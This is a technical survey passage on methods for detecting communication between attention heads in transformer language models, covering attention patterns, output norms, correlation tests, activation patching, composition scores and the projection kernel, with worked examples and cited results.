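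Sender C writes in a direction that the receiver reads. It raises both scores by the same amount, which is more than B raises one of them. This has no effect on the attention pattern, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If B and C both write, the scores are 9 and 5, and the weight on key 1 is 0.98, the same as with B alone.

This applies only to attention patterns. If the receiver's OV matrix responds to what C writes, C would still pass information by V-composition. The receiver's attention weights sum to 1, so it would carry over what C writes in full, no matter how it divides its attention.

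Layer normalisation complicates the case of sender A because, ignoring the recentring step, it divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. When only B writes at key 1, the vector there is (0, 1, 1) and the divisor is 0.82, which raises the second coordinate to 1.22 and the weight on key 1 to 0.99. If A writes there as well, the vector becomes (10, 1, 1) and the divisor 5.83, so the second coordinate shrinks to 0.17 and the weight falls to 0.67.

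So A can weaken B's message even though the receiver doesn't read the direction A writes in. The vector (−10, 0, 0) would have had the same effect, so only the size of A's output matters here. To test whether a receiver responds to the content of a sender's output, an experimenter can keep the divisor at its original value.

### Large numbers with little information behind them

Many heads give most of their attention to an attention sink, usually the first token but sometimes a punctuation mark or a common word such as "of". The value vector at a sink is often close to zero. When it is, the measure from Kobayashi and colleagues correctly shows that the head takes little from the sink.

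The value vector doesn't have to be zero, though. In a model like GPT-2, the first token can't attend to any other token, so its vectors are the same in every text that begins with it. A head that attends almost entirely to the first token therefore writes nearly the same vector whatever text follows. This vector could have a large norm, and zeroing it might harm the model's predictions, but replacing it with the head's output on another text that begins with the same token would change almost nothing. An output norm measured on one text can't distinguish such a constant vector from one that carries information about the text.

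Direction helps to show what an attention sink contributes to a head's output. Chen and colleagues added a start token to IOI prompts and looked at the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. For each position, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector that the OV matrix produces there and the heads' actual output. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Over ten prompts, it averaged 0.93 for the correct name and 0.08 for the start token.

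The start token therefore had almost no influence on the direction of the output, however much attention it received. This is stronger evidence against attention weight as a measure of influence than against vector length, because if the start token's vector had still been long after multiplication by its attention weight, it would have moved the output towards its own direction and raised the cosine, unless vectors from other positions cancelled it.

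Liu and colleagues tested output norms more directly. They looked for heads whose output norm rises as a text becomes more like a story, and found 2 in GPT-2 small, 3 in Gemma-2-2B and 28 in Llama-3.1-8B. If these heads help the model with stories, removing them should damage its predictions more on texts that are more story-like. The correlation between damage and story-likeness was −0.01, 0.13 and 0.27 in the three models. For neurons and learned features they selected by their activations, the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.86. Heads whose output norm rises with story-likeness may therefore contribute little to predicting stories, although other heads may have made up for the loss because so few were removed.

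### Weak signals with large effects

A signal that looks faint can still have a large effect. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama 2-7B reassembles words that have been split into pieces. They split "poor" into "po" and "or", then compared the model's vector at "or" in a late layer with its vector for the unsplit word. The cosine similarity was 0.91, so the model had largely recovered the word. For "error", split into "err" and "or", the cosine similarity was only 0.48.

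Next they ran the model on the failed word but replaced the output of layer 1's attention heads at "or" with their output from the run on the successful word. If the heads pass on what the first piece was, the late vector should now resemble "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, the patch closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs in similarity to the successful word. Patching three of the layer's heads closed 39%. Patching head 27 alone closed 17%, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, so patching all three had more effect than the sum of those two patches. Nearly all of the effect came through the value vectors at the first piece. Patching queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect.

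Yet the output of these three heads hardly resembled the word. Its mean cosine with the embedding of the whole word was 0.053, against −0.01 for the other heads. That is small but probably not noise, since the cosine of two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions is typically around 0.016. A search for heads that write the word itself would probably have missed all three. Busigin and Pinter conclude that the heads make a small contribution, which the MLP in the same layer combines with the second piece to form the word.

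The result doesn't show that a short vector can have a large effect. Cosine measures only direction, so the three heads may have written long vectors that mostly pointed in other directions, and the MLP may respond to those. The immediate receiver is also an MLP rather than an attention head. The study does show that a poor match with the direction an experimenter expects is not evidence of a weak effect. Head 30.7 in the sycophancy study by Jain and colleagues is more relevant because ablation flagged it but output norms didn't.

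### What size can establish

A near-zero output does put a limit on transmission. If a sender adds aⱼ at position j, and the divisor in layer normalisation stays fixed, the receiver's attention score changes by at most

|Δsᵢⱼ| ≤ ‖W_QKᵀ xᵢ‖ · ‖aⱼ‖

If no score changes by more than 0.01, no attention weight can change by more than about 2% of its value. A similar limit holds for the receiver's values, except that the first factor is replaced by the most that the OV matrix can stretch any vector. The threshold for "near zero" therefore depends on the receiver. In the example above, the first factor is 4, so a vector of length 0.01 could change a score by no more than 0.04, but the same vector could strongly affect a receiver with a factor of 400.

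Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how well small outputs identify heads that a model can do without. They compared 12 ways of scoring heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive. Choosing heads by attention to the first token let them zero an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other 11 scores for each model let them zero 12.2%, though picking the best of 11 favors the alternatives. Still, one score, a head's average output norm divided by the average for its layer, ranked first in 8 of the 14 models.

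Some of the heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed must have been writing almost half as much as an average head. In OLMo-2 7B Instruct, one of the models, marking 15% of heads as inactive required a threshold of about 0.46 times the layer's average norm, and the researchers could zero as many as 19.5%. The limit on how much effect a small output can have therefore can't explain why the model still worked without these heads. Either MMLU didn't require what they wrote or other heads compensated, so the result doesn't show that they passed no information to other heads.

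A head's small output on one kind of text is also weak evidence of how it behaves on other kinds. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama 2-7B, which found that the effect of zeroing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub.

The length of a larger output is informative if the experimenter measures only the part that the receiver reads. For K-composition, the experimenter computes the sender's contribution to each key's score, xᵢᵀ W_QK aⱼ, and takes the standard deviation across keys, which removes any shift common to all of them. In the three-sender example, the contributions are 0 and 0 for A, 4 and 0 for B, and 5 and 5 for C. The standard deviations are 0, 2 and 0, so this measure correctly detects only B.

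Chen and colleagues based their attribution method on this quantity and tested related scores in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed one component at a time from the input of all later attention heads and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and this drop in performance ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. However, the scores add up a component's effects on every later head, and the removal affected queries and values as well as keys. The results support projection as a guide to how much a sender matters to later attention overall, but the experiment didn't test it on a single pair of heads.

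## Evidence from correlations across prompts, and what a failed correlation shows

Attention patterns and output norms describe one head at a time. A correlation test compares two heads over many prompts to see whether they vary together. The experimenter chooses one number to describe the sender and another to describe the receiver, records both on every prompt, and computes

r = Σₚ (aₚ − ā)(bₚ − b̄) / √( Σₚ (aₚ − ā)² · Σₚ (bₚ − b̄)² )

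Here aₚ and bₚ are the two numbers on prompt p, and ā and b̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and around 0 if they have no linear relation. In the IOI task, for example, a could be the output of S-inhibition head 8.6 at the last token, projected onto some direction, and b could be the attention that name-mover head 9.9 gives to "Mary". Output norms and attention to a particular token are common choices.

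The test needs no interventions, so an experimenter can screen all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small from the same set of runs. Some evidence also suggests that correlations reflect real connections. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* looked at pairs of MLP neurons in which the first neuron's write direction and the second's read direction have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation between their activations was 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. But each neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, so one number describes everything it sends. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 dimensions, so one number omits most of what it can send.

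### Comparing whole vectors

*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) records every head's query at each token of the model's answer, rather than reducing each head to one number. It then compares heads by canonical correlation, which finds the directions in two sets of vectors that vary together most closely. The strongest similarities become links in a graph, like the graphs neuroscientists draw of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. The links have no direction, so the graph can't show which head is the sender. The graph also keeps a fixed proportion of all possible links, so it would have just as many even if no two heads communicated.

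Representational similarity analysis (RSA), another method from neuroscience, tests whether two sets of vectors group the same prompts in the same way. It has four steps:

1. Record a head's output vector on each of n prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every two of these vectors, which gives an n-by-n table.
3. Make a second table for comparison. It can come from another head, or from a hypothesis, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share some property and a 0 for each pair that don't.
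4. Correlate the entries of the two tables, counting each pair of prompts once.

Suppose four prompts cover every combination of concept (antonym or synonym) and format (open-ended or multiple-choice). They form six pairs, two of which share a concept. If a head's outputs have a similarity of 0.9 for those two pairs and 0.1 for the other four, its score for "groups prompts by concept" is 1. If the two pairs that share a format have the 0.9 similarity instead, the score is −0.5.

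RSA uses only the similarities between prompts within each head, so it can compare two heads that write in completely different directions. For the same reason, it can't show whether the receiver reads what the sender writes. If two senders have the same similarities between prompts, they get the same score, even if the receiver's matrices map one sender's vectors to zero and the receiver reads the other's in full.

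### How a real link can leave no correlation

In each row of the table below, a sender changes a receiver's attention scores, but the correlation test doesn't detect it. The receiver can attend to two keys, and its value is key 1's lead, which is the score for key 1 minus the score for key 2. The values are for four prompts.

| Reason for the failure | Sender's number | Lead of key 1 | Correlation | Lead without the sender |
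|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender writes the same vector every time | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Undefined | −1, 0, 1, 2 |
| Effect changes sign with the query | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, −1, 3, −3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Another sender makes up the difference | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Undefined | 0, 1, 3, 4 |
| Output norm is the wrong number | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 4, 0, 4 | Undefined | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The correlation is undefined when either number stays constant, because the formula then divides by zero. In real data, small fluctuations unrelated to the link would usually give a value near zero instead.

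**A constant sender.** Removing the sender in the top row lowers the weight on key 1 from 0.95 to 0.27 on the first prompt, so the receiver depends on it. The failed correlation shows only that the sender's output doesn't help to tell these four prompts apart. It might on other prompts. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so a head that signals "some name occurs twice" could write the same output on all of them. Adding sentences with three unrelated names, like those Wang and colleagues used for their ablations, would make the signal vary.

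Pooling prompts can hide an effect that changes sign. Suppose the sender's signal has strength s and the query multiplies it by q, so the lead is s × q. If q is +1 and −1 equally often at every value of s, the correlation between s and the lead is exactly zero across all prompts, even though it is 1 among the prompts with q = +1 and −1 among those with q = −1.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, measured how much the effect of one head on another depends on the task. They gave models facts about which arrows connect three points A, B and C, then used the same facts to ask either whether A leads to C through B or whether a direct arrow runs from A to C. They shifted an earlier head's output by two standard deviations in each direction along a chosen line and measured how far a later head's output moved along a line of its own. In Falcon-H1-1.5B,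 the average response was −0.0145 standard deviations per standard deviation of change for the path question and +0.001 for the direct-arrow question. The second value is so close to zero that the effect is better described as nearly vanishing than as reversing. The same earlier head's effect on a different head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, Mohapatra and Bassett also estimated how a change in one head's output affects a later head's output. For each prompt, they made one estimate before and one after editing the model's activations to switch it to a different task. Using the estimate for the matching task instead of the average of the two reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. Pooling across tasks can therefore increase the error much more in one model than in another.

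Pooling also hid correlations in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026). Xu grouped heads that focus their attention on the same prompts, then checked how well these groups matched types of head such as "previous-token", on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its many MLPs ("experts"), the match on ordinary text was 0.006. Xu then sorted the prompts into four sets according to which experts they used. The match rose to 0.191 in one set but stayed below 0.09 in the others. Smaller sets could produce a higher maximum by luck, but ten random divisions into four sets never gave a match above 0.151.

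**A saturated softmax.** With two keys, a lead of 10 in score gives key 1 a weight of 0.99995. If the sender's signal weakens and the lead falls to 9, the weight is still 0.99988. The same drop from 1 to 0 would lower the weight from 0.73 to 0.50. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so in principle it could detect even the tiny change. But models often store attention weights as 16-bit numbers, which round both values to 1. Even with more precise numbers, a few prompts on which the two keys have close scores can dominate the correlation. Correlating the sender with the lead instead of the weight avoids the problem. The receiver writes almost the same thing either way, so the null result for the weight is partly right, but it doesn't show that the sender has no effect on the receiver's scores.

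**Senders that substitute for one another.** In the third row of the table, a second sender contributes 0, 1, 3 and 4 on the four prompts, so the two senders' total is always 4. The receiver's number never changes, although the first sender supplies the whole lead on one prompt and none of it on another. Unlike self-repair, this substitution happens without ablation.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* provides evidence that heads can share a job in this way. Ablating the five induction heads of GPT-2 small removed 60.8% of the model's gain from repeated text. Ablating these five and 25 other heads with closely related weights removed 94.7%, while ablating random sets of 30 heads removed a median of 1.9%. The 25 other heads had little effect individually. One head's behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to what the receivers get in total, although these results don't show that the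 heads take turns from prompt to prompt.

A correlation can fail because the experimenter measured the wrong thing. The sender in the last row of the table writes (1, 0) on two prompts and (0, 1) on the other two, and the receiver reads only the second coordinate and multiplies it by 4. The norm of the sender's output is always 1, so it doesn't vary with the lead, but the second coordinate correlates perfectly with it. The experimenter might also measure at the wrong position, such as by recording the S-inhibition heads' output at "Mary" instead of at the last token. And a correlation with the receiver's attention can miss V-composition, which affects only what the receiver writes.

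Mutual information measures any kind of statistical dependence, so it would detect the effect that changes sign, where a larger s goes with a lead further from zero. But it is zero whenever one of the numbers is constant, so in the other three rows the experimenter needs different prompts, different measurements or an intervention.

### Correlation without a link

Two heads can also correlate perfectly when neither affects the other. Suppose an earlier component writes a signal with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four prompts. Head A copies it, and a later head B reads the original signal and doubles it. The correlation between their outputs is 1, but replacing A's output would leave B's unchanged.

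Such common causes are probably widespread. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted each head's keys from those of one other head, using about 30,000 tokens of web text. In Llama-3.1 8B, the prediction explained more than half of the variance for 75% of the pairs, with a median of 57%, although a later passage gives the median as about 50%. In OLMo-2 7B, the best predictor of a head was usually in the same layer by the end of training. Heads in the same layer work in parallel on the same stream vector and can't pass information to each other. Their keys are similar because their key matrices read overlapping parts of the stream. Training produces this overlap, since the prediction explained less than 5% of the variance on average in an untrained model. The value matrices overlap much less, so the risk of a false positive depends on which vectors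 the experimenter compares.

Xu tried to separate direct relations between heads from indirect ones. For each of 2,000 prompts, Xu marked a head as "on" if its largest attention weight was above that head's own median. Xu then fitted a model that predicts each head's state from the states of all the others. If two heads are still correlated in this model, no other head's on-off state explains the correlation in a simple way, but an MLP or the text itself might. Xu therefore ablated the most promising group of heads in each case and compared the result with ablating five random sets of the same size.

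| Model and text | Heads in group | Layers | Change in loss | Change for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | Seven layers, 0 to 9 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | 0 and 1 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | 0 to 3 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural (one set of prompts) | 22 | Eight layers, 0 to 15 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

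A higher loss means worse predictions, so the groups of heads in the four tests on OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B were useful to the models. The loss understates the effect in Pythia on natural text, where the model's raw score for the correct token fell by 3.0. The OLMoE group comes from the prompts in which sorting by experts had revealed a correlation. That correlation was probably real, but removing these heads improved the model's predictions, even more so on the other prompts (by 1.25).

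Xu suggests that heads may be active together because they share an upstream cause, or because their outputs all make the model perform worse. Even in a useful group, there may be no head that passes information to another. The most clearly separated group in the study, found in OLMo 1B on synthetic text, was useful, but its five heads are all in layer 0, so none can send information to another. Ablation can confirm that a group of correlated heads matters to the output without showing that the heads communicate.

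The four successes also don't depend on correlation alone, because Xu used head types based on attention patterns to choose both the number of groups and the group to test. Five random sets are too few to estimate the normal spread well. OLMo's accuracy on the synthetic text was only 1% before any ablation.

### Heads chosen by similarity and heads chosen by patching

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared a correlational method of choosing heads with a causal one. They gave four models examples of seven relations, such as antonyms and past tenses, in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple choice. With representational similarity analysis (RSA), the correlational method, they looked for heads whose outputs group the 1,050 prompts by relation, whatever the format. With activation patching, the causal method,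 they looked for heads that can restore the right answer when a prompt's examples are mismatched ("House → Cold, Eagle → Small"). They tested each head by replacing its output on the mismatched prompts with its average output on intact ones ("Hot → Cold, Big → Small").

The two methods chose almost entirely different heads. The table shows how many heads were on both lists, with the number expected for random lists in brackets. The expected number is K²/N for two lists of K heads from a model with N heads.

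| Model | Shared heads in the top 20 | Shared heads in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 (0.4) | 28 (10) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 (0.1) | 6 (2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 (0.5) | 39 (13) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 (0.1) | 13 (2) |

The longer lists overlap more than expected by chance, so patching a head is somewhat more likely to have an effect if its RSA score is high. But someone who studied only the 20 heads with the highest RSA scores would miss most of those with the largest effects. RSA and patching measure different things. RSA gives higher scores to heads whose outputs depend less on the format, but a head can help produce the right answer while also representing the format. The heads chosen by patching, for instance, had nearly perpendicular outputs for open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same relation.

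Opiełka and colleagues checked whether patching had missed the RSA heads because it replaced outputs only with those from the same format. They repeated the patching in Llama 3.1 70B across all six combinations of two different formats. In each combination, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the original top five from patching and none of the top five from RSA.

Even so, the outputs of the RSA heads can influence the model. Opiełka and colleagues summed these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts to make a "concept vector". They multiplied it by 10 and added it to the residual stream on prompts that gave examples of antonyms followed by examples of English-to-French translation. For the query "salty", the model had given "sweet" a probability of 2%. Concept vectors made from English, French and multiple-choice prompts raised this by 49, 54 and 35 percentage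 points respectively. The heads may therefore strengthen a relation already in the prompt, an effect that patching into prompts with mismatched examples would not detect. But multiplying by 10 may produce an effect that the heads never have in normal use.

Opiełka and colleagues consider two explanations for the split. The RSA heads may detect the relation and pass it to the heads that patching found, or the two sets may work independently. Neither RSA nor patching one head at a time can show which explanation is right. An experimenter could find out by changing the RSA heads' outputs only in the inputs to the heads that patching found.

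*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) used similarity analysis to decide where to look for the heads, then patching to find them. It studied models that take both images and text. The model is given two sample images with the same made-up name and must pick which of two other images shares it. One option repeats the samples' pattern, such as small-large-small, with new objects, and the other repeats the samples' objects in a different pattern.

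For each layer, they compared the similarities among the four images with two hypothetical tables. In one table, each image resembles the image with the same pattern; in the other, it resembles the image with the same objects. In two of the Qwen3.5 models, early layers matched the object table better and later layers matched the pattern table better. But the tables themselves have a correlation of −0.5, so a layer that matches one perfectly must score −0.5 on the other. Part of the apparent switch is therefore built into the measure.

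Minegishi and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They then patched individual heads in Gemma-4-26B with outputs from a prompt with the two options swapped. Most heads had a negligible effect. The exceptions were head 28.12, which favored the matching pattern, and head 12.11, which favored the matching objects. This agrees with the order that the layers suggested. Zeroing the three strongest pattern heads reduced the model's direct answers to chance, but when the model reasoned step by step first, it still chose the matching pattern every time. These results show that the heads matter for direct answers, but not whether head 12.11 sends anything to head 28.12, because each patch changed what all later components received and the researchers measured only the final answer.

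### What to check before concluding that nothing passes

For example, the link between duplicate-token head 3.0 and S-inhibition head 7.9 runs through values. An experimenter could easily miss it after finding no correlation between the first head's output norm and the second head's attention to the second "John".

1. **Check that both numbers vary.** If the norm hardly changes from one IOI sentence to the next, the test could not have succeeded. The experimenter should add sentences without a repeated name and compare the spread of each number before and after.

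2. **Measure what the receiver reads.** For this link, the relevant quantity is the vector A_ij W_OV a_j, where a_j is what head 3.0 writes at the second "John". For a link through keys or queries, it is the sender's contribution to the differences between attention scores. The experimenter should also analyse different kinds of prompt separately, in case the effect changes sign.

3. **Change only the sender.** The prompt and every other earlier component should stay the same. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) did this for a group of heads that write information about token position. It removed the 20 dimensions that contain most of this information from those heads' outputs and recorded how much each later head's attention pattern changed. The changes were largest in layer 2 and became smaller with depth. As a check,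 the paper removed the same dimensions from other heads in layer 1. This raised the model's loss by only 0.0003, compared with 0.0117 for the heads that write position. Removing 20 random dimensions raised it by 0.0011.

4. **State the smallest effect that the test could have detected.** Without this, a null result could mean that there is no link or that there were too few prompts.

In the position experiment, a change in a late head might have come through a head in layer 2, so it is hard to attribute a positive result to a direct link. A null result is more informative because it is evidence against indirect effects as well as direct ones, unless the two cancel.

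For a correlation over n independent prompts, the smallest value that a test at the usual 5% level would detect four times out of five is about

|r| = tanh(2.8 / √(n − 3))

The smallest detectable correlation is 0.39 for 50 prompts and 0.09 for 1,000. For an intervention, the smallest detectable average change is about 2.8σ/√n, where n is the number of prompts and σ is the standard deviation of the change across them. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.5 in one key's attention score, this is a change of 0.14 in the score, which could alter that key's weight by at most 0.035. A confidence interval gives the largest average effect compatible with the data.

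An average change of zero can hide large changes in opposite directions, so the experimenter should also report the average size of the change, ignoring its sign. This average is never negative, so it needs a control. Mohapatra and Bassett, for example, measured squared changes in the receiver and compared them with the effects of vectors of the same length whose coordinates they had shuffled or whose signs they had flipped at random.

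Similar prompts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. Mohapatra and Bassett used 128 prompts in most of their models, but these came from only 16 sets of names, so they computed confidence intervals by resampling the sets rather than individual prompts. If a model responded identically to all the prompts in a set, the effective sample size would be 16, and the smallest detectable average change would rise from 0.25 to 0.70 standard deviations.

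## Evidence from the weights

Unlike attention patterns, output norms and correlations, the weights don't depend on the prompts that the experimenter runs. The product of a receiver's matrix and a sender's matrix gives the receiver's response to anything the sender could write, so an experimenter can look for links without running the model. In GPT-2 small this product is a 768-by-768 matrix, and it is hard to reduce it to a number that separates the pairs of heads that work together from the others.

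### The composition score

Take K-composition. Let y be the weighted average of the vectors that the sender attends to, so that it writes a = W_OV y at position j. Its contribution to the receiver's attention score is

xᵢᵀ W_QK a = xᵢᵀ (W_QK W_OV) y

where W_QK belongs to the receiver and W_OV to the sender. The product in brackets contains everything about the link that doesn't depend on the input. The other two routes use a different matrix for the receiver:

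| Route | Receiver's matrix R | Sender's matrix W |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | W_QK | W_OV |
| Queries | W_QKᵀ | W_OV |
| Values | W_OV | W_OV |

The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, is

C = ‖RW‖_F / (‖R‖_F ‖W‖_F)

The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squares of M's entries. If v is a random vector of length 1, the average squared length of Mv is ‖M‖_F²/d, where d is the width of the stream. The numerator of C therefore measures how strongly the receiver responds, on average, when the sender's input is random. Dividing by the two norms removes the overall scale, so C measures how well the two heads' directions match but doesn't measure how large the message is. For example, multiplying all the sender's weights by 10 leaves C unchanged.

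The case where the sender changes both the query and the key doesn't need a separate score. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* proves that the normalised size of the term for this case can't exceed either the pair's K-composition score or its Q-composition score. In GPT-2 small, it was never more than 0.35 times the smaller of the two.

Layer normalisation causes only a small problem here. The rescaling that remains after folding multiplies everything the receiver reads at a position by the same number, so it doesn't change which senders score highest.

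### What goes into a high score

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into simple parts. For the sender,

W = Σ_ℓ s_ℓ a_ℓ b_ℓᵀ

Each part responds to input along one direction, b_ℓ, and writes along another, a_ℓ, with a gain of s_ℓ. The receiver's matrix splits in the same way into parts that read along v_k with gain σ_k and give a response along u_k. The directions in each set have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Multiplying the two sums gives

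RW = Σ_k Σ_ℓ σ_k s_ℓ (v_k · a_ℓ) u_k b_ℓᵀ

The dot product v_k · a_ℓ is the cosine of the angle θ_kℓ between a direction the receiver reads and one the sender writes. Because the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the b's, the squared Frobenius norm is just the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing by ‖R‖_F² = Σσ_k² and ‖W‖_F² = Σs_ℓ² leaves

C² = Σ_k Σ_ℓ p_k q_ℓ cos² θ_kℓ

Here p_k is the share of the receiver's total squared gain that belongs to direction k, and q_ℓ is the corresponding share for the sender. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines.

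Suppose a sender writes in two directions and a receiver reads from the same two. If the receiver's shares are (0.9, 0.1) and the sender's are (0.1, 0.9), C² is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If both have shares of (0.9, 0.1), C² is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The overlap between the heads is the same in both cases, and only the gains differ.

C reaches 1 only when both heads use the same single direction. Two heads that share all 64 of their directions, with equal gains, have a C of 1/√64, or 0.125. A very high score therefore means that the heads match on a few strong directions, because broad overlap produces only a modest score.

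The formula also gives the chance level for C. Randomly rotating one head's directions would make each squared cosine average 1/d, because the squared cosines between one direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. C² would then also average 1/d, whatever the gains. This corresponds to a C of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small, which has a width of d = 768, and about 0.016 in a model with a width of 4,096, so raw scores from models of different widths aren't comparable.

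### From toy models to GPT-2 small

Elhage and colleagues found high K-composition scores between previous-token heads and induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, repeated the comparison on a public model of the same type and got a less clear result. Only one of the two strongest previous-token heads had a high composition score with the strongest induction head, and many other pairs also scored fairly high. They treat this as a weakness of the score, but they didn't ablate either head's link to the induction head, so the low score could also be correct.

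GPT-2 small is a harder and better test because researchers had already used interventions to establish several links in its IOI circuit. Merullo and colleagues found that heads known to work together didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random heads.

They got a clearer signal by splitting the sender's OV matrix into its 64 parts and scoring each part separately against the receiver. For part ℓ, the squared score is

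C_ℓ² = Σ_k p_k cos² θ_kℓ

and the squared score of the whole head is the average of these, weighted by the sender's gains: C² = Σ_ℓ q_ℓ C_ℓ². This shows how a link can disappear in the total. A part with a C_ℓ² of 0.05 matches the receiver far better than chance. If it has only 2% of the sender's squared gain, though, it adds 0.001 to C², which is less than the chance level of 0.0013.

For S-inhibition head 8.6 and name-mover head 9.9, one part scored five standard deviations above the average part. The largest of 64 normally distributed values is usually only about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so this score is unlikely to be luck. The other S-inhibition heads each had a similar dominant part. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two parts that stood out in its link through values to S-inhibition head 7.9.

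Merullo and colleagues then removed these parts from the weights and measured the effect with an inhibition score, which is the attention that head 9.9 gives to "Mary" minus the attention it gives to the first "John". The score averaged about 0.7 in the intact model. Removing the best-matching part of a single S-inhibition head lowered it by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where removal had little effect.

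The inhibition score was still about 0.3 after keeping only the best-matching part of each S-inhibition head, but it was 0.04 after keeping only the part with the largest gain. The name-mover head evidently doesn't read what these heads write most strongly.

They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of the direction in which its best-matching part writes. The sign of the multiple determined whether head 9.9 avoided the name that came first in the sentence or the one that came second. This agrees with the earlier patching experiments, in which the S-inhibition heads passed on mainly position.

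Like any ablation of a whole head, these edits affect every component that reads the head's output, so some of the effect of head 7.9 on head 9.9 could pass through layer 8.

The method failed for K-composition, where no part stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. This is likely because a previous-token head has to pass on more information than an S-inhibition head. An S-inhibition head only has to signal "first name" or "second name", for which one direction is enough. A previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, so its message probably takes up many directions, none of them dominant.

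The score for the whole head can work better in such a case. With this score, *The Communication Map* found that head 4.11 ranks first among all possible senders for K-composition with each of the five induction heads the paper identified in GPT-2 small. The whole-head score seems to suit messages spread over many directions, while scoring the parts separately seems to suit messages in one or two. An experimenter who doesn't yet know what a link carries has no obvious way to choose between them.

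Merullo and colleagues then looked for the rest of the IOI circuit in the weights. They started from the dominant part of head 7.9 and listed the heads that scored highest with it as senders or receivers. Many of these heads belonged to the circuit. But the search started from a part they already knew to be important, and they judged the match by eye.

### Subspaces without gains

Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few directions with large gains. Their alternative, the projection kernel, treats all the directions a head can use as equally important. It takes the 64-dimensional space that the sender can write to and the 64-dimensional space from which the receiver computes its queries, keys or values. It then adds up the squared cosines between a set of perpendicular directions for one space and a set for the other:

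PK = Σ_k Σ_ℓ cos² θ_kℓ

The result lies between 0 and 64. If the dimensions that the two spaces don't share are perpendicular, the result equals the number of dimensions they do share, so it is 2 in both versions of the two-direction example. For two random 64-dimensional spaces in GPT-2 small, the expected result is 64²/768, or about 5.3.

Across all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, the projection kernel and the composition score largely agree. Their rank correlation is 0.885 for Q-composition, 0.844 for K-composition and 0.866 for V-composition. But the agreement disappears among the pairs in the top 3% on either measure, where the correlations are −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186 respectively. These pairs matter most because people look for links among the high scores.

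Part of this drop, however, comes from how the group was selected. A pair enters the group by scoring high on either measure, so many pairs are high on one and lower on the other. For two normally distributed measures with an overall correlation of 0.87, this selection alone would reduce the correlation to roughly 0.2. The correlation for V-composition is about that. The correlations for Q- and K-composition are clearly lower, so the measures probably do disagree about the strongest candidates for those two types.

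Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the projection kernel with the composition score by labelling 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with types from the IOI circuit and checking how high each measure ranked them. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.25. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

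This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test checks whether high-scoring pairs contain labelled heads, not whether the two heads in each pair are linked. A high-scoring pair of heads from the IOI circuit would count as a success even if neither passed information to the other.

The individual links are more informative. The known link from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name-mover head 9.6 has one of the 20 highest Q-composition scores on the projection kernel. Links from previous-token heads to induction heads rank high for K-composition. For V-composition, only one of the top 20 pairs joins two labelled heads, 10.0 and 11.3, and it isn't one of the value links in the IOI circuit. Merullo and colleagues had found a clear signal for one of those value links, from 3.0 to 7.9, after splitting the sender into parts.

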